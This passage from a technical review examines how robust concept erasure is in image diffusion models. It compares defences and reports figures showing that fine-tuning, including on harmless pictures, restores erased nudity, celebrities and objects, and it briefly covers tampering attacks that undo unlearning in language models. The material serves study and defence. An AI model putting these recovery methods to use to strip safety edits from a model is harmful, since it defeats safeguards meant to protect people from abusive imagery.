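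TRuST and HiRM may be especially vulnerable to attacks that use the starting noise. TRuST changes only the cross-attention layers. UCE, RECE and MACE also edit those layers, and TINA brought nudity back at least 80% of the time against each of them. HiRM changes only the text encoder, as AdvUnlearn does, and TINA succeeded against AdvUnlearn 79% of the time. TRuST might still do better, because it chooses weights by their effect on the finished picture, whereas UCE solves for a few embeddings. But if Mansi and colleagues are right that the concept of a dog is spread across the whole network, editing only the cross-attention layers will probably leave enough of it for an attack that needs no text to recover.

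## Attacks that change the model's weights

Anyone who downloads an erased model can change its weights as well as choose its inputs. They can train the model further, store its weights at lower precision or merge them with another model's. Input-side defences don't help, because the attacker can delete a prompt filter, and training against hostile prompts, embeddings or noise protects only the exact weights the developer released.

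Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose original weights are public, so a real attacker would have no reason to repair an erased copy. The results matter more for future models that developers release only in erased form. They also matter for ordinary users, because many people fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures and can undo the erasure by accident. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models without seeing the weights, and *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) warns that this too can bring suppressed content back.

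### Rounding and merging

The erased weights are $\theta = \theta^* + \Delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the original weights and $\Delta$ is the developer's edit. Lower precision leaves each weight fewer possible values, only 16 in a 4-bit format. If the edit to a weight is too small to change which value it rounds to, the result is the same as rounding the original weight, and that part of the edit is lost. In theory, methods that keep $\Delta$ small to protect other images are therefore the most vulnerable. The 16-bit formats that Mansi and colleagues tried on TRuST are probably too fine to test this.

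Merging often means averaging. Suppose the other model descends from the same original but nobody erased anything from it, so its weights are $\theta^* + \Delta'$. Mixing in a share $\lambda$ of it gives

$$(1-\lambda)(\theta^* + \Delta) + \lambda(\theta^* + \Delta') = \theta^* + (1-\lambda)\Delta + \lambda\Delta'$$

Averaging an unlearned model's weights equally with those of a model that lacks the edit keeps half of the edit. Only testing can show whether that half still suppresses the concept, and the studies below all test further training instead.

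### Training on pictures of the concept

Liu and Zhang (*Erased or Dormant?*, 2025) erased ten everyday objects with ESD and UCE, then trained the erased models in two ways. One was DreamBooth, which teaches an image generator a new subject from a few photographs. The other reversed ESD's training target to pull the model towards the concept. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of the original model's images.

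| Stage | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| After erasure | 0.5% | 11.2% |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0% | 58.3% |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7% | 48.8% |

When Liu and Zhang timed the two methods on one object, neither took more than seven minutes on a single GPU.

Recovery is clearly easy, but the experiment is weaker evidence on whether the concept had survived erasure. DreamBooth can teach a model a new subject, and there was no comparison with a model that was never trained on these objects. With UCE, chain saws became easier to recognise after recovery (98.5%) than in the original model (77.3%), so the training pictures probably contributed to the result.

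The reversed target could be better evidence, depending on which model it comes from. Liu and Zhang build it from a model's predictions but don't say whether that model is the original or the erased one. If it is the erased model, ESD must have left nearly everything in place, but if it is the original, the training simply copied the concept back.

### Harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even when the training pictures don't show it. In *The Illusion of Unlearning* (2025), George, Dasaraju and colleagues fine-tuned erased models on ten related subjects, one after another. When the erased concept was golf balls, the subjects included golf clubs, tennis balls and piano keyboards. They made 50 pictures per subject with a different image generator and used a classifier to remove any that showed the erased concept. The table gives the share of the models' images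 in which a classifier found the concept, before and after all ten rounds.

| Method | Golf ball | Van Gogh's style | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% → 54% | 8% → 44% | 24% → 73% |
| SalUn | 0% → 46% | 15% → 70% | – |
| MACE | 0% → 15% | – | 16% → 70% |
| UCE | 1% → 11% | 31% → 53% | – |
| Receler | 0% → 4% | 0% → 13% | 0% → 61% |

This is stronger evidence of residual knowledge than the DreamBooth test, because a model can't learn what a golf ball looks like from pictures that don't contain one. George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier's detection rate and the CLIP score both pass a threshold. By that rule, MACE and Receler count as robust on nudity, even though the classifier found nudity in 70% of MACE's images and 61% of Receler's.

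In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) had already found the same effect with seven methods. They erased 100 celebrities and then fine-tuned on other celebrities. They also erased cars, ships and birds and then fine-tuned on other objects. SDD, one of the methods, trains the model to treat the concept's name like an empty prompt.

| Method | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---|---|
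| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% |
| SDD | 56% → 97% | 0% → 36% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% |
| Scissorhands | 8% → 89% | 40% → 99.9% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 83% → 91% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% |

In a smaller test with MACE, erased celebrities began to reappear after 20 training steps. Some fine-tuned models also generated an erased object, such as a car, when prompted for a different one, such as an airplane.

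UCE was among the weakest methods against learned words and half-finished pictures, so it is surprising that it is the most stable here. This may be because UCE mainly cuts the link between a name and its image. A learned word could produce the image without that link, while fine-tuning on other celebrities would do little to restore it. Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that UCE maps the name directly to something more general, such as "a person". SalUn, in contrast, resisted learned words, which brought nudity back only 2.8% of the time in the tests by Xiang and colleagues, but harmless fine-tuning restored most of the celebrities.

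UCE may not be stable, though, because its results depend heavily on how the developer sets it up. After UCE erased golf balls, a classifier still found them in 1% of images in George and colleagues' tests and in 68.5% in Liu and Zhang's.

### Why unrelated training can undo an edit

Let $L_e$ be a loss that is low when the concept is well erased, and let $g$ be the gradient of the ordinary fine-tuning loss. One training step of size $\tau$ changes the erasure loss by about

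$$L_e(\theta - \tau g) - L_e(\theta) \approx -\tau\, g^T \nabla L_e + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\, g^T H g$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. If erasure training has converged, $\nabla L_e$ is close to zero and the first term almost disappears. The second term remains, and where the loss curves sharply, even a small step can raise it a lot. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, suspect that existing methods end up in such places, because their training considers only the current weights and ignores nearby ones.

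Suriyakumar and colleagues study a much simpler case, a linear model that predicts the noise as $W x_t$. They trace the concept's return to overlap between the directions that the new pictures train and the directions of the erased concept. Their model doesn't actually need the overlap. If $P$ projects onto the erased directions and erasure has made $PW = 0$, the gradient there is

$$P\,\nabla_W L = -2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; P$$

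whatever the pictures show, because the added noise reaches every direction and predicting it lowers the loss. This explains why the weights start to move again. It doesn't explain why a particular face comes back, since a model can learn to remove noise in some direction without learning what belongs there.

### Defences that prepare for fine-tuning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, try to make generating harmful images a new and difficult task for the model by pushing the latents it predicts for harmful prompts away from those for clean ones. They then attacked the defended models by training them on sexual images for 20 steps. Detectors flagged 20% and 26% of the images from two versions of the defence, slightly fewer than before the attack, and 46% of those from the undefended model.

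The two versions had started at 25% and 27%, so they were stable but not very safe. Pan and colleagues also trained a stronger version, which stayed below 4% for 200 steps. Its images were much worse, with an FID of about 30 compared with 14 for the original model.

Meta-unlearning, from Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, simulates the attack while the developer is still training. At each step, the developer fine-tunes a temporary copy on images of the concept, $D_f$, to get weights $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. Alongside the usual erasure loss, the developer then minimises

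$$L_{\text{meta}} = -L(\theta_{\text{FT}}; D_f) - \zeta\left[L(\theta_{\text{FT}}; D_r) - L(\theta; D_r)\right]$$

where $L$ is the ordinary diffusion loss, $D_r$ is a set of harmless images and $\zeta$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term makes the copy bad at the concept even after fine-tuning. The second makes fine-tuning damage related harmless concepts too, so that someone who retrains nudity should also lose the ability to draw a woman. In one example, the model drew no human features after a single step of such training, but its images of women improved again within a dozen steps.

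The table shows how often a detector found nudity after different numbers of training steps on harmful images.

| Model | 0 steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.3% | 19.0% | 21.8% | 30.3% | 34.5% |
| ESD with meta-unlearning | 0.0% | 8.5% | 13.4% | 23.9% | 26.1% |
| SDD | 1.4% | 33.1% | 57.0% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| SDD with meta-unlearning | 0.0% | 20.4% | 45.1% | 42.3% | 48.6% |
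| RECE | 4.9% | 16.2% | 19.7% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4.2% | 7.0% | 10.6% | 15.5% | 13.4% |

Meta-unlearning mainly delays the concept's return. The defended ESD model had recovered slightly more of the concept after 200 steps than the undefended one had after 100. The defence worked much better against harmless fine-tuning, where every defended model stayed below 8% for all 300 steps. It did almost nothing against prompt attacks, as UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 64.79% of the time against RECE alone and 62.68% after Gao and colleagues added their defence.

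ResAlign, the method of Li, Gu and colleagues, also simulates fine-tuning but penalises the harm that comes back:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\right]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at denoising harmful images, and $R$ keeps its other predictions near the original's. Computing the gradient of the last term through every simulated step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned weights as the solution of a single problem, which balances the fine-tuning loss against distance from the starting point:

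$$\theta_{\text{FT}} \approx \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\|\theta' - \theta\|_2^2$$

The gradient then depends only on where fine-tuning ends. The simulated runs last 5 to 30 steps, while the main tests use 200 steps on one of two harmless datasets, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB. The table gives the share of I2P images with nudity. For the original model, this share is 36.0% and the FID is 16.90.

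| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.31 |
| Pan and colleagues, noise version | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.21 |
| Pan and colleagues, latent version | 18.3% | 24.7% | 28.3% | 31.69 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.18 |

ResAlign is clearly the strongest of these defences, and its nudity rate stayed low in a test of up to 500 fine-tuning steps. Most of the gain comes from varying the data in the simulated runs. With a fixed set-up, nudity returned in 18.3% of images after fine-tuning on DreamBench++, and varied data cut this to 3.2%. But the rate rose when Li, Gu and colleagues mixed unsafe pictures into the training data. They consider perfect resistance to harmful data extremely hard and perhaps impossible, because an attacker can always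 teach the model the concept as if it were new.

A faster defence is to give an erased model some extra training. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, choose concepts that look like the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and find the directions in which the network's activations vary for those concepts. They then train the model further, removing those directions from every update. This takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for meta-unlearning.

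In a test modelled on that of George and colleagues, the defence kept recognition of Van Gogh's style in an ESD-u model below the 30% threshold for revival, though the rate peaked at 28.6%. It also delayed the return of golf balls from one round of fine-tuning to four. With ESD-x, golf balls returned after four rounds with or without the defence.

Aladawi and colleagues restrict only their own updates to the weights. Anyone who fine-tunes the model later can move the weights in any direction, so, contrary to their claim, the method doesn't guarantee that the erasure will survive later fine-tuning.

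### Why a result at one budget does not extend to a larger one

Let $R_b(\theta)$ be the set of all weights that someone can reach from $\theta$ with a training budget $b$. A larger budget $b'$ allows everything the smaller one does, so

$$\max_{\theta' \in R_b(\theta)} \mathrm{ASR}(\theta') \;\le\; \max_{\theta' \in R_{b'}(\theta)} \mathrm{ASR}(\theta')$$

A low ASR at $b$ does not give an upper bound on the right-hand side. A low ASR in one training run does not determine the left-hand side either, since another run with the same budget might reach a higher ASR. The budget includes the number and kind of pictures, the choice of weights to train, and the number of steps. TRuST's good result after 30 steps on nude images is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform after 300.

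The defence of Pan and colleagues, for example, held for 20 training steps on harmful images, but in tests by Li, Gu and colleagues, 200 steps on harmless images roughly tripled the noise version's rate. The two groups used different prompts and training data, so the number of steps may not be the only reason their results differ.

Defences that simulate fine-tuning also shape the loss only around the weights that the simulated runs reach, and their approximations become less accurate further from those weights. Protection can still extend beyond the simulated budget, as it did for ResAlign, which simulated 30 steps and gave protection up to 500, but only testing at the larger budget can establish this.

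Enough training can teach the concept to any capable image model, so the fairest measure of erasure is how much faster the concept can be trained into an erased model than into one that never learned it. The results above don't include that comparison.

### What language models add

Researchers have studied weight attacks in more depth on language models. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues attacked models trained to forget dangerous knowledge, both through their inputs and by changing their internals. They could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The success of tampering also gave a conservative estimate of how well new input attacks would do, so they recommend it as a test even for models whose weights stay private. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) also reports that relearning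 usually restored the forgotten material immediately. It suggests that ordinary unlearning leaves the relevant circuits dormant, where gradients can't reach them, and that simulating an attack reactivates the circuits so that training can remove them.

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, far more than models that received only later safety training, with no measurable loss of other abilities. They could still use the dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

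The lesson about testing only partly applies to image models. Harmless fine-tuning can't provide a cautious estimate of robustness to other attacks, because UCE barely changed under it but failed badly against learned words. Training on pictures of the concept is a more demanding test, and it restored much of what UCE had erased.

Filtering probably carries over less well to image models. Expert knowledge about pathogens consists of many specific facts that a model can't easily infer from its other training data, but many visual concepts are combinations of simpler ones. A model trained without nudity would still learn about bodies, skin and poses, and Gao and colleagues give the survival of concepts such as "skin" as one reason why fine-tuning restores nudity so easily. DreamBooth also shows that image models can learn a new subject from only a few photographs.

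The filtered versions of Stable Diffusion are weak evidence either way, because the filtering was far from complete. Version 2.0 still produced about half as many flagged images as version 1.4. Pan and colleagues found that, before any harmful fine-tuning, 36% of version 2.1's images for sexual prompts contained harmful content, compared with 44% for version 1.4. *HOSE* (2026) lists data filtering among the measures that users can often bypass with prompts or fine-tuning.

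Filtering may work better for concepts that a model can't easily assemble from others, such as a particular person's face. It may also protect better against learned words than against further training, since Pham and colleagues found that textual inversion worked much worse on concepts missing from the training data. Testing either idea properly would require training a large image model from scratch on strictly filtered data, which few groups outside large companies can afford.

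## What wider robustness costs in other images

A defence that withstands more attacks usually has to change how the model responds to more inputs, including some requests for harmless pictures. For example, *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports that erasing "nudity" also lowers the quality of images of "woman" or "person". Researchers disagree about whether developers can avoid this loss of quality, partly because the usual quality scores miss much of it.

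### Why related pictures suffer

The same weight matrices process every prompt, so an edit meant for "Van Gogh" can also change the output for "sunflowers".

Suppose a developer erases a concept by removing the directions $e_1, \dots, e_k$ (each of length one and at right angles to the others) from the embedding space. A harmless embedding $x$ then becomes $Px$ and loses

$$\|x\|_2^2 - \|Px\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (e_i^T x)^2, \qquad P = I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i e_i^T$$

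No term in the sum is negative, so removing another direction to stop another attack cannot reduce the loss.

Suppose a developer wants to erase Van Gogh's style (the numbers here are made up). Let $x$ be the unit-length embedding for sunflowers. If the embedding of the artist's name has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with $x$, removing its direction reduces the squared length of $x$ by 4%. To stop learned words, the developer also removes a vector learned from Van Gogh's paintings. Many of these show flowers, so the vector encodes flowers as well as brushwork. If its component orthogonal to the name has a similarity of 0.5 with $x$, the total loss rises to 29%, and it affects every request for sunflowers, including photographs. A real network isn't linear, but TRuST's erasure of Van Gogh also harmed flowers and trees the most.

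### Losses among neighbouring concepts

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on 33 concepts, including celebrities, artists' styles, cartoon characters and explicit content. For each concept, they chose the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP, generated ten images per word and counted how many showed what the word named. The table gives averages over the four categories.

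| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts | Erased concept, Ring-A-Bell | Related words | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.9% | 49.1% | 59.2% | 13.20 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 25.2% | 53.5% | 13.82 |
| Ablating Concepts | 30.1% | 28.0% | 52.8% | 14.20 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 19.6% | 50.2% | 16.57 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 10.7% | 31.6% | 15.19 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 15.30 |
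| ESD | 14.3% | 14.8% | 26.0% | 14.53 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 16.6% | 13.1% | 32.57 |

The four methods that best resisted Ring-A-Bell also lost the most related words. But robustness doesn't explain all the damage, because Selective Amnesia was less robust than Receler and kept fewer than half as many related words. Some losses were odd. After Receler erased Pikachu, the model drew a banana in one image out of ten, down from eight, presumably because both are yellow.

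Erasing one artist without affecting similar ones seems especially hard. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a set of over 100 concepts grouped by how they relate to the erased one. After erasing one artist, they requested work by others with a similar style. A classifier recognised the requested artist in 69.0% of the original model's images, 61.0% of UCE's, 27.4% of AdvUnlearn's and 22.8% of Receler's. Familiar pairs such as "sun and moon" were less affected. Erasing one half of a pair reduced recognition of the other from 88.5% to 57.5% with Receler and hardly changed it with UCE.

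Listing neighbouring concepts as ones to preserve can reduce the damage to them, but it may also weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and similar animals to the preserved set, images of those animals improved, but cats gradually came back. The evidence is only a few sample images, though we would expect this result if the concepts share directions.

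Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found large losses even outside the erased concept's immediate neighbourhood. Their benchmark, SEE, combines 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts. In the original model's images, a classifier recognised 92.2% of the objects that erasure should have left intact. After erasure with six methods, it recognised between 53.3% and 66.9%. RECE erased best and preserved second best, while SPM came last on both, so better erasure did not consistently come with worse preservation.

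Erasure also made the model give one object's attributes to another more often. With a prompt such as "a blue couch and a potted plant", the original model gave the plant the couch's colour 35.0% of the time. Erasing "couch" raised the rate to between 52.1% and 61.1%. Part of this increase may occur because the plant is the only object left to be blue, rather than because erasure damaged the model's ability to assign colours.

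### What FID and CLIP scores miss

FID compares whole collections of images, usually generated from everyday captions. If 1% of the captions mention a neighbour of the erased concept, losing that neighbour completely changes only 1% of the images. In the tests by Moon and colleagues, ESD and Ablating Concepts had almost the same FID (14.53 and 14.20), but ESD kept half as many related words. Safe Latent Diffusion had a worse FID than either, yet kept nearly as many related words as Ablating Concepts. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) calls such measures coarse and describes a shift towards tests of near neighbours and of prompts that combine several things.

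In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran tests of the second kind on 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which developers had erased nudity. They used T2I-CompBench++, which scores how well a model follows harmless prompts specifying the colours, shapes, positions and numbers of objects. In the table, erasure success is measured on 200 ordinary I2P prompts without any attack, and the CLIP score on a separate set of neutral prompts.

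| Model | Erasure success | Composition score | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.321 | 0.247 | 17.87 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.241 | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.236 | 18.34 |
| ResAlign (utility version) | 100% | 0.312 | 0.234 | 18.49 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 0.228 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100% | 0.203 | 0.189 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.201 | 22.97 |

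AdvUnlearn and ResAlign erased nudity equally well and have practically the same FID, but AdvUnlearn lost 36.6% of its composition score and ResAlign lost 2.8%. Their CLIP scores also reflect this difference, though SalUn ranks above AdvUnlearn on CLIP score and below it on composition score. So, at least on suitable prompts, CLIP scores can reveal damage of this kind that FID mostly misses.

AdvUnlearn declined less on GenEval, another composition benchmark, where its average score fell by 10.2%, about as much as ESD's. AdvUnlearn still drew single objects as well as the original model did, but its score for two objects in one picture fell from 0.351 to 0.199.

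Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that erasure and composition consistently trade off, but ACE and ResAlign are clear exceptions in their table. Neither result establishes how much robustness harms other images, because the study used ordinary prompts.

### A lower bound, and what it assumes

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that the cost is unavoidable whenever concepts overlap inside the network. They take the average activation of one cross-attention layer at one denoising step. The region $R_c$ of a concept $c$ is the set of activations from prompts whose images show it. After widening every region by a fixed radius, they define the overlap of the erased concept $u$ as

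$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\left(R_u \cap \bigcup_{c \ne u} R_c\right)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_u)}$$

Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability with which any text prompt still produces the concept, and $\gamma$ a limit on how far erasure moves the activations, on average, for prompts about other concepts. Their theorem is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

so if $\kappa$ is above zero, $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ can't both be zero.

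The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is smoothness, which means that the probability of drawing a concept changes by at most $L$ times the distance the activation moves. If a prompt always gave a horse and now gives one with probability at most $\varepsilon$, its activation must therefore have moved by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$. The second is that successful erasure moves every activation originally in the horse region by some minimum distance, including activations from prompts for other animals. The proof also needs a further regularity assumption to relate a share of the region's volume to a share of the prompts about other concepts. These shares are different quantities because most other concepts are far from horses.

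Even if all of this holds, the theorem bounds how far activations move inside the network and doesn't show that any picture gets worse. Smoothness guarantees only that small movements have small effects, so a donkey prompt's activation could move a long way and still produce a good picture of a donkey.

In principle, wider robustness need not make other images worse. An output filter could run the original model, discard any picture that shows a horse, and draw again until one doesn't. The result would never show a horse, and any prompt that never produced one would behave exactly as before. The filter leaves the model itself unchanged, but none of the results here proves that a network couldn't learn to behave the same way.

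The experiments by Wang and colleagues are better evidence than the theorem that wider robustness harms other images. They erased dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles with 13 methods, and also tried indirect prompts that leave out the name, such as "a jockey at the racetrack". The original model drew the erased concept for 58.7% of these prompts. STEREO cut this to 3.5% but kept only 18.0% of the original model's success on neighbouring concepts. UCE kept 88.6%, but it failed to erase the concept in about a fifth of images when the prompt named it. No method averaged both above 90% on erasure and above 80% on neighbours, though TRuST came fairly close, with 94.2% on erasure and 76.4% on neighbours. Lu and colleagues had found the same trade-off with gradient ascent.

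STEREO's losses grew with the measured overlap. It kept 32.0% of the neighbours of "castle" ($\kappa$ about 0.27) and 1.8% of those of "dog" (about 0.89). But the neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "horse" include "mare" and "foal". A model that can no longer draw dogs should not be able to draw labradors either, so much of the loss for "dog" is arguably successful erasure. Some of the damage is real, because STEREO also spoiled images of donkeys and kept only 70.8% of its success on unrelated concepts. For five further targets, including fish, trees and cars, neighbour preservation averaged over four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8% as overlap rose. Wang and colleagues did not test styles, people or harmful content.

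Two other papers offer formal results. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, claim a guarantee against all adversarial prompts for their method, SCORE. They train a model against a second network that looks at each image and guesses whether the prompt contained the concept. If training reaches the ideal equilibrium against a perfect guesser, images from the two groups of prompts have the same distribution:

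$$P(X \mid C = 1) = P(X \mid C = 0)$$

Here $X$ is the image, and $C$ is 1 if the prompt contains the concept. This condition is the wrong one for safety, because a model that put a horse in every picture would satisfy it. It also concerns averages over each group, so one unusual prompt could still produce the concept. The proof assumes that an attacker's images follow the same distribution. Fu and colleagues also state that erasure must reduce quality somewhat, but they only sketch the proof and don't derive the constants in the bound.

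*Z-Erase* (2026), a method for diffusion transformers, bounds how much training can worsen the abilities the model is meant to keep. The bound relies on a first-order approximation and doesn't guarantee that the concept is gone.

### Where a concept ends

The labrador problem appears throughout these benchmarks. Moon and colleagues note that "concept" has no standard definition. In SEE, erasing an object should also erase everything below it in a hierarchy, so "vehicle" includes cars and "car" includes red cars. The six methods failed badly by that rule. After they erased "vehicle", a classifier still found a vehicle in 92% to 95% of images when prompts named particular kinds of vehicle. Wang and colleagues would count some of these images as good preservation of a neighbouring concept rather than failed erasure.

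A claim of full removal must be defined by which pictures the model must not produce, which it must still produce, and perhaps which borderline cases could acceptably go either way. The concept's name is not enough to settle this, and neither are experiments, because the choice depends on the purpose of the erasure. Someone erasing a cartoon character for copyright reasons may want to block close imitations, while someone erasing a breed of dog probably wants to keep other breeds.

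Even when a concept's boundary is clear, a model may still be able to rebuild the concept from the parts it retains. The racetrack prompt contains only harmless words, but together they can bring back a horse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to context that spreads a concept over many words. A model that can draw donkeys, zebras, saddles and jockeys has most of what it needs to draw a horse. The developer can remove some of these parts, which harms ordinary pictures, or weaken the model's ability to combine them, which is roughly the damage that Komaei Koma and colleagues measured. Blocking only the finished combination should do less harm, but the edit then has to work however someone asks for the horse.

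### Methods that report little loss

Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, made an early attempt to show a model exactly what to forget. Training it to forget an explicit picture of a woman in a forest could also damage women and forests. Their method, DUO, therefore pairs each unsafe picture $x^-$ with a safe version $x^+$. To make the safe version, they add some noise to the unsafe picture and remove it again while steering away from nudity, which keeps most of the scene. They then train the model to prefer the safe picture. If

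$$d(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|_2^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\|_2^2$$

measures how much worse the new model is than the original at denoising a picture $x$, the loss for each pair is essentially

$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta\left[d(x^+) - d(x^-)\right]\right) + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T)\|_2^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are constants. The first term makes the model worse at the unsafe picture relative to the safe one. The second keeps its output on pure noise close to the original's. The paired pictures tell the model where the boundary is, at least for nudity. Violence was too varied, so Park and colleagues split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained on each separately and merged the results. They report strong resistance to prompt attacks and Concept Inversion without significant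 loss of quality, but they measured quality with FID, CLIP scores and similarity to the original model's images, which leaves open how well DUO preserves close neighbours and composition.

*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) introduced PARSE, the strongest recent evidence that the trade-off is not necessary. The first of PARSE's three steps measures how each token in the text encoder's vocabulary steers the denoising, using the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. Tokens that steer most like the target go on the list to erase if CLIP also finds the target in images made from them. All other tokens go on the list to retain.

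Second, PARSE turns both lists into directions in the space of cross-attention values. With the retained directions as the columns of $R$ and the erased ones as the columns of $E$, it removes from $E$ whatever the two share, and then projects out the rest:

$$E \leftarrow \mathrm{orth}\left((I - RR^T)\,E\right), \qquad P = I - EE^T$$

Here $\mathrm{orth}$ makes the columns perpendicular and of length one. Any vector $r$ built from the retained directions satisfies $Pr = r$, so the edit doesn't change it. In the earlier example, PARSE would remove only the part of Van Gogh's paintings that sunflowers don't share.

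Third, PARSE searches for new words with textual inversion, as STEREO does. It adds a word's direction to the erased set only if enough of that direction lies outside both the retained and the already erased directions, and it repeats this process up to five times. The table lists success rates for Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, then FID. The original model's FID is 14.23.

| Erased concept | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | PARSE |
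|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 67.7%, 5.4%, FID 15.82 | 5.4%, 5.4%, FID 16.71 | 3.4%, 5.4%, FID 14.24 |
| Van Gogh's style | 54.9%, 4.0%, FID 14.48 | 16.9%, 0.0%, FID 16.25 | 6.0%, 0.0%, FID 14.30 |
| Garbage truck | 91.3%, 2.0%, FID 14.98 | 9.8%, 0.0%, FID 16.42 | 8.6%, 0.0%, FID 14.42 |

PARSE matches or beats STEREO in every comparison and has almost no effect on FID. CLIP scores on everyday captions also hardly changed, from 31.36 before erasing nudity to 31.30 after. Protecting the retained directions did not make the model easier to attack. Without that protection, FID for nudity rose to 15.20 and Concept Inversion succeeded slightly more often, at 4.2%. Without the search for new words, Concept Inversion succeeded 24.0% of the time. The edit takes 10.7 minutes, after a one-time vocabulary analysis of about five hours on several GPUs.

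However, these scores are weak evidence about neighbouring concepts. AdvUnlearn's FID also barely changes when it erases Van Gogh's style, yet in EraseBench it lost most of its ability to imitate similar artists. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur tested retained concepts directly for five targets and found less change than with other methods, but PARSE had itself selected those concepts for protection. They also show it generating a good tow truck after erasing "garbage truck", which is encouraging but only one example. A test on neighbours that PARSE had not selected would be more convincing.

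The protection can't be exact either. The retained list has about 40,000 tokens on average, but each value vector is a linear function of an embedding with 768 numbers, so the vectors span at most 768 independent directions. That many tokens would normally span all of them and leave nothing to erase. PARSE presumably protects a smaller set of directions that approximately covers the retained tokens.

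Saha, Anguluri and Gaur also propose a combined score, BEUS, which is the harmonic mean of $1 - \mathrm{ASR}$ and $1/(1+\log(1+\mathrm{FID}))$. With natural logarithms, a model with the same FID as PARSE would score 0.42 if no attack succeeded and 0.35 if half of them did. Two models with similar BEUS can therefore differ greatly in robustness. BEUS also measures quality only through FID, so it misses damage to neighbouring concepts, as FID does.

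PARSE's results make it likely that developers can resist known text-based attacks with much less damage to other images than STEREO's results suggested. But the attacks in PARSE all work through text, and its edit deliberately keeps whatever the erased concept shares with harmless ones. Attacks that start from a partial image or chosen initial noise could use those shared parts, and damage to other images would be hardest to avoid if developers removed those parts too.

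## What a comprehensive robustness evaluation would need

Most developers, including PARSE's, test a new method against only some of the threat types. Figures from other papers can't fill the gaps, because reported success rates for the same attack against the same method can differ widely. The two rates for MMA-Diffusion against ESD are not the only example.

### One attack, three scores

The table shows success rates for nudity from three papers, all from 2026.

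| Paper | Stable Diffusion version | AdvUnlearn, UnlearnDiffAtk | MACE, UnlearnDiffAtk | AdvUnlearn, P4D | MACE, P4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miksa and colleagues | 1.4 | 3.40% | 41.93% | – | – |
| Mansi and colleagues | 1.5 | 21.1% | 17.6% | 20.0% | 14.6% |
| Xiang and colleagues | 1.4 | 23.24% | 81.69% | 18.31% | 75.35% |

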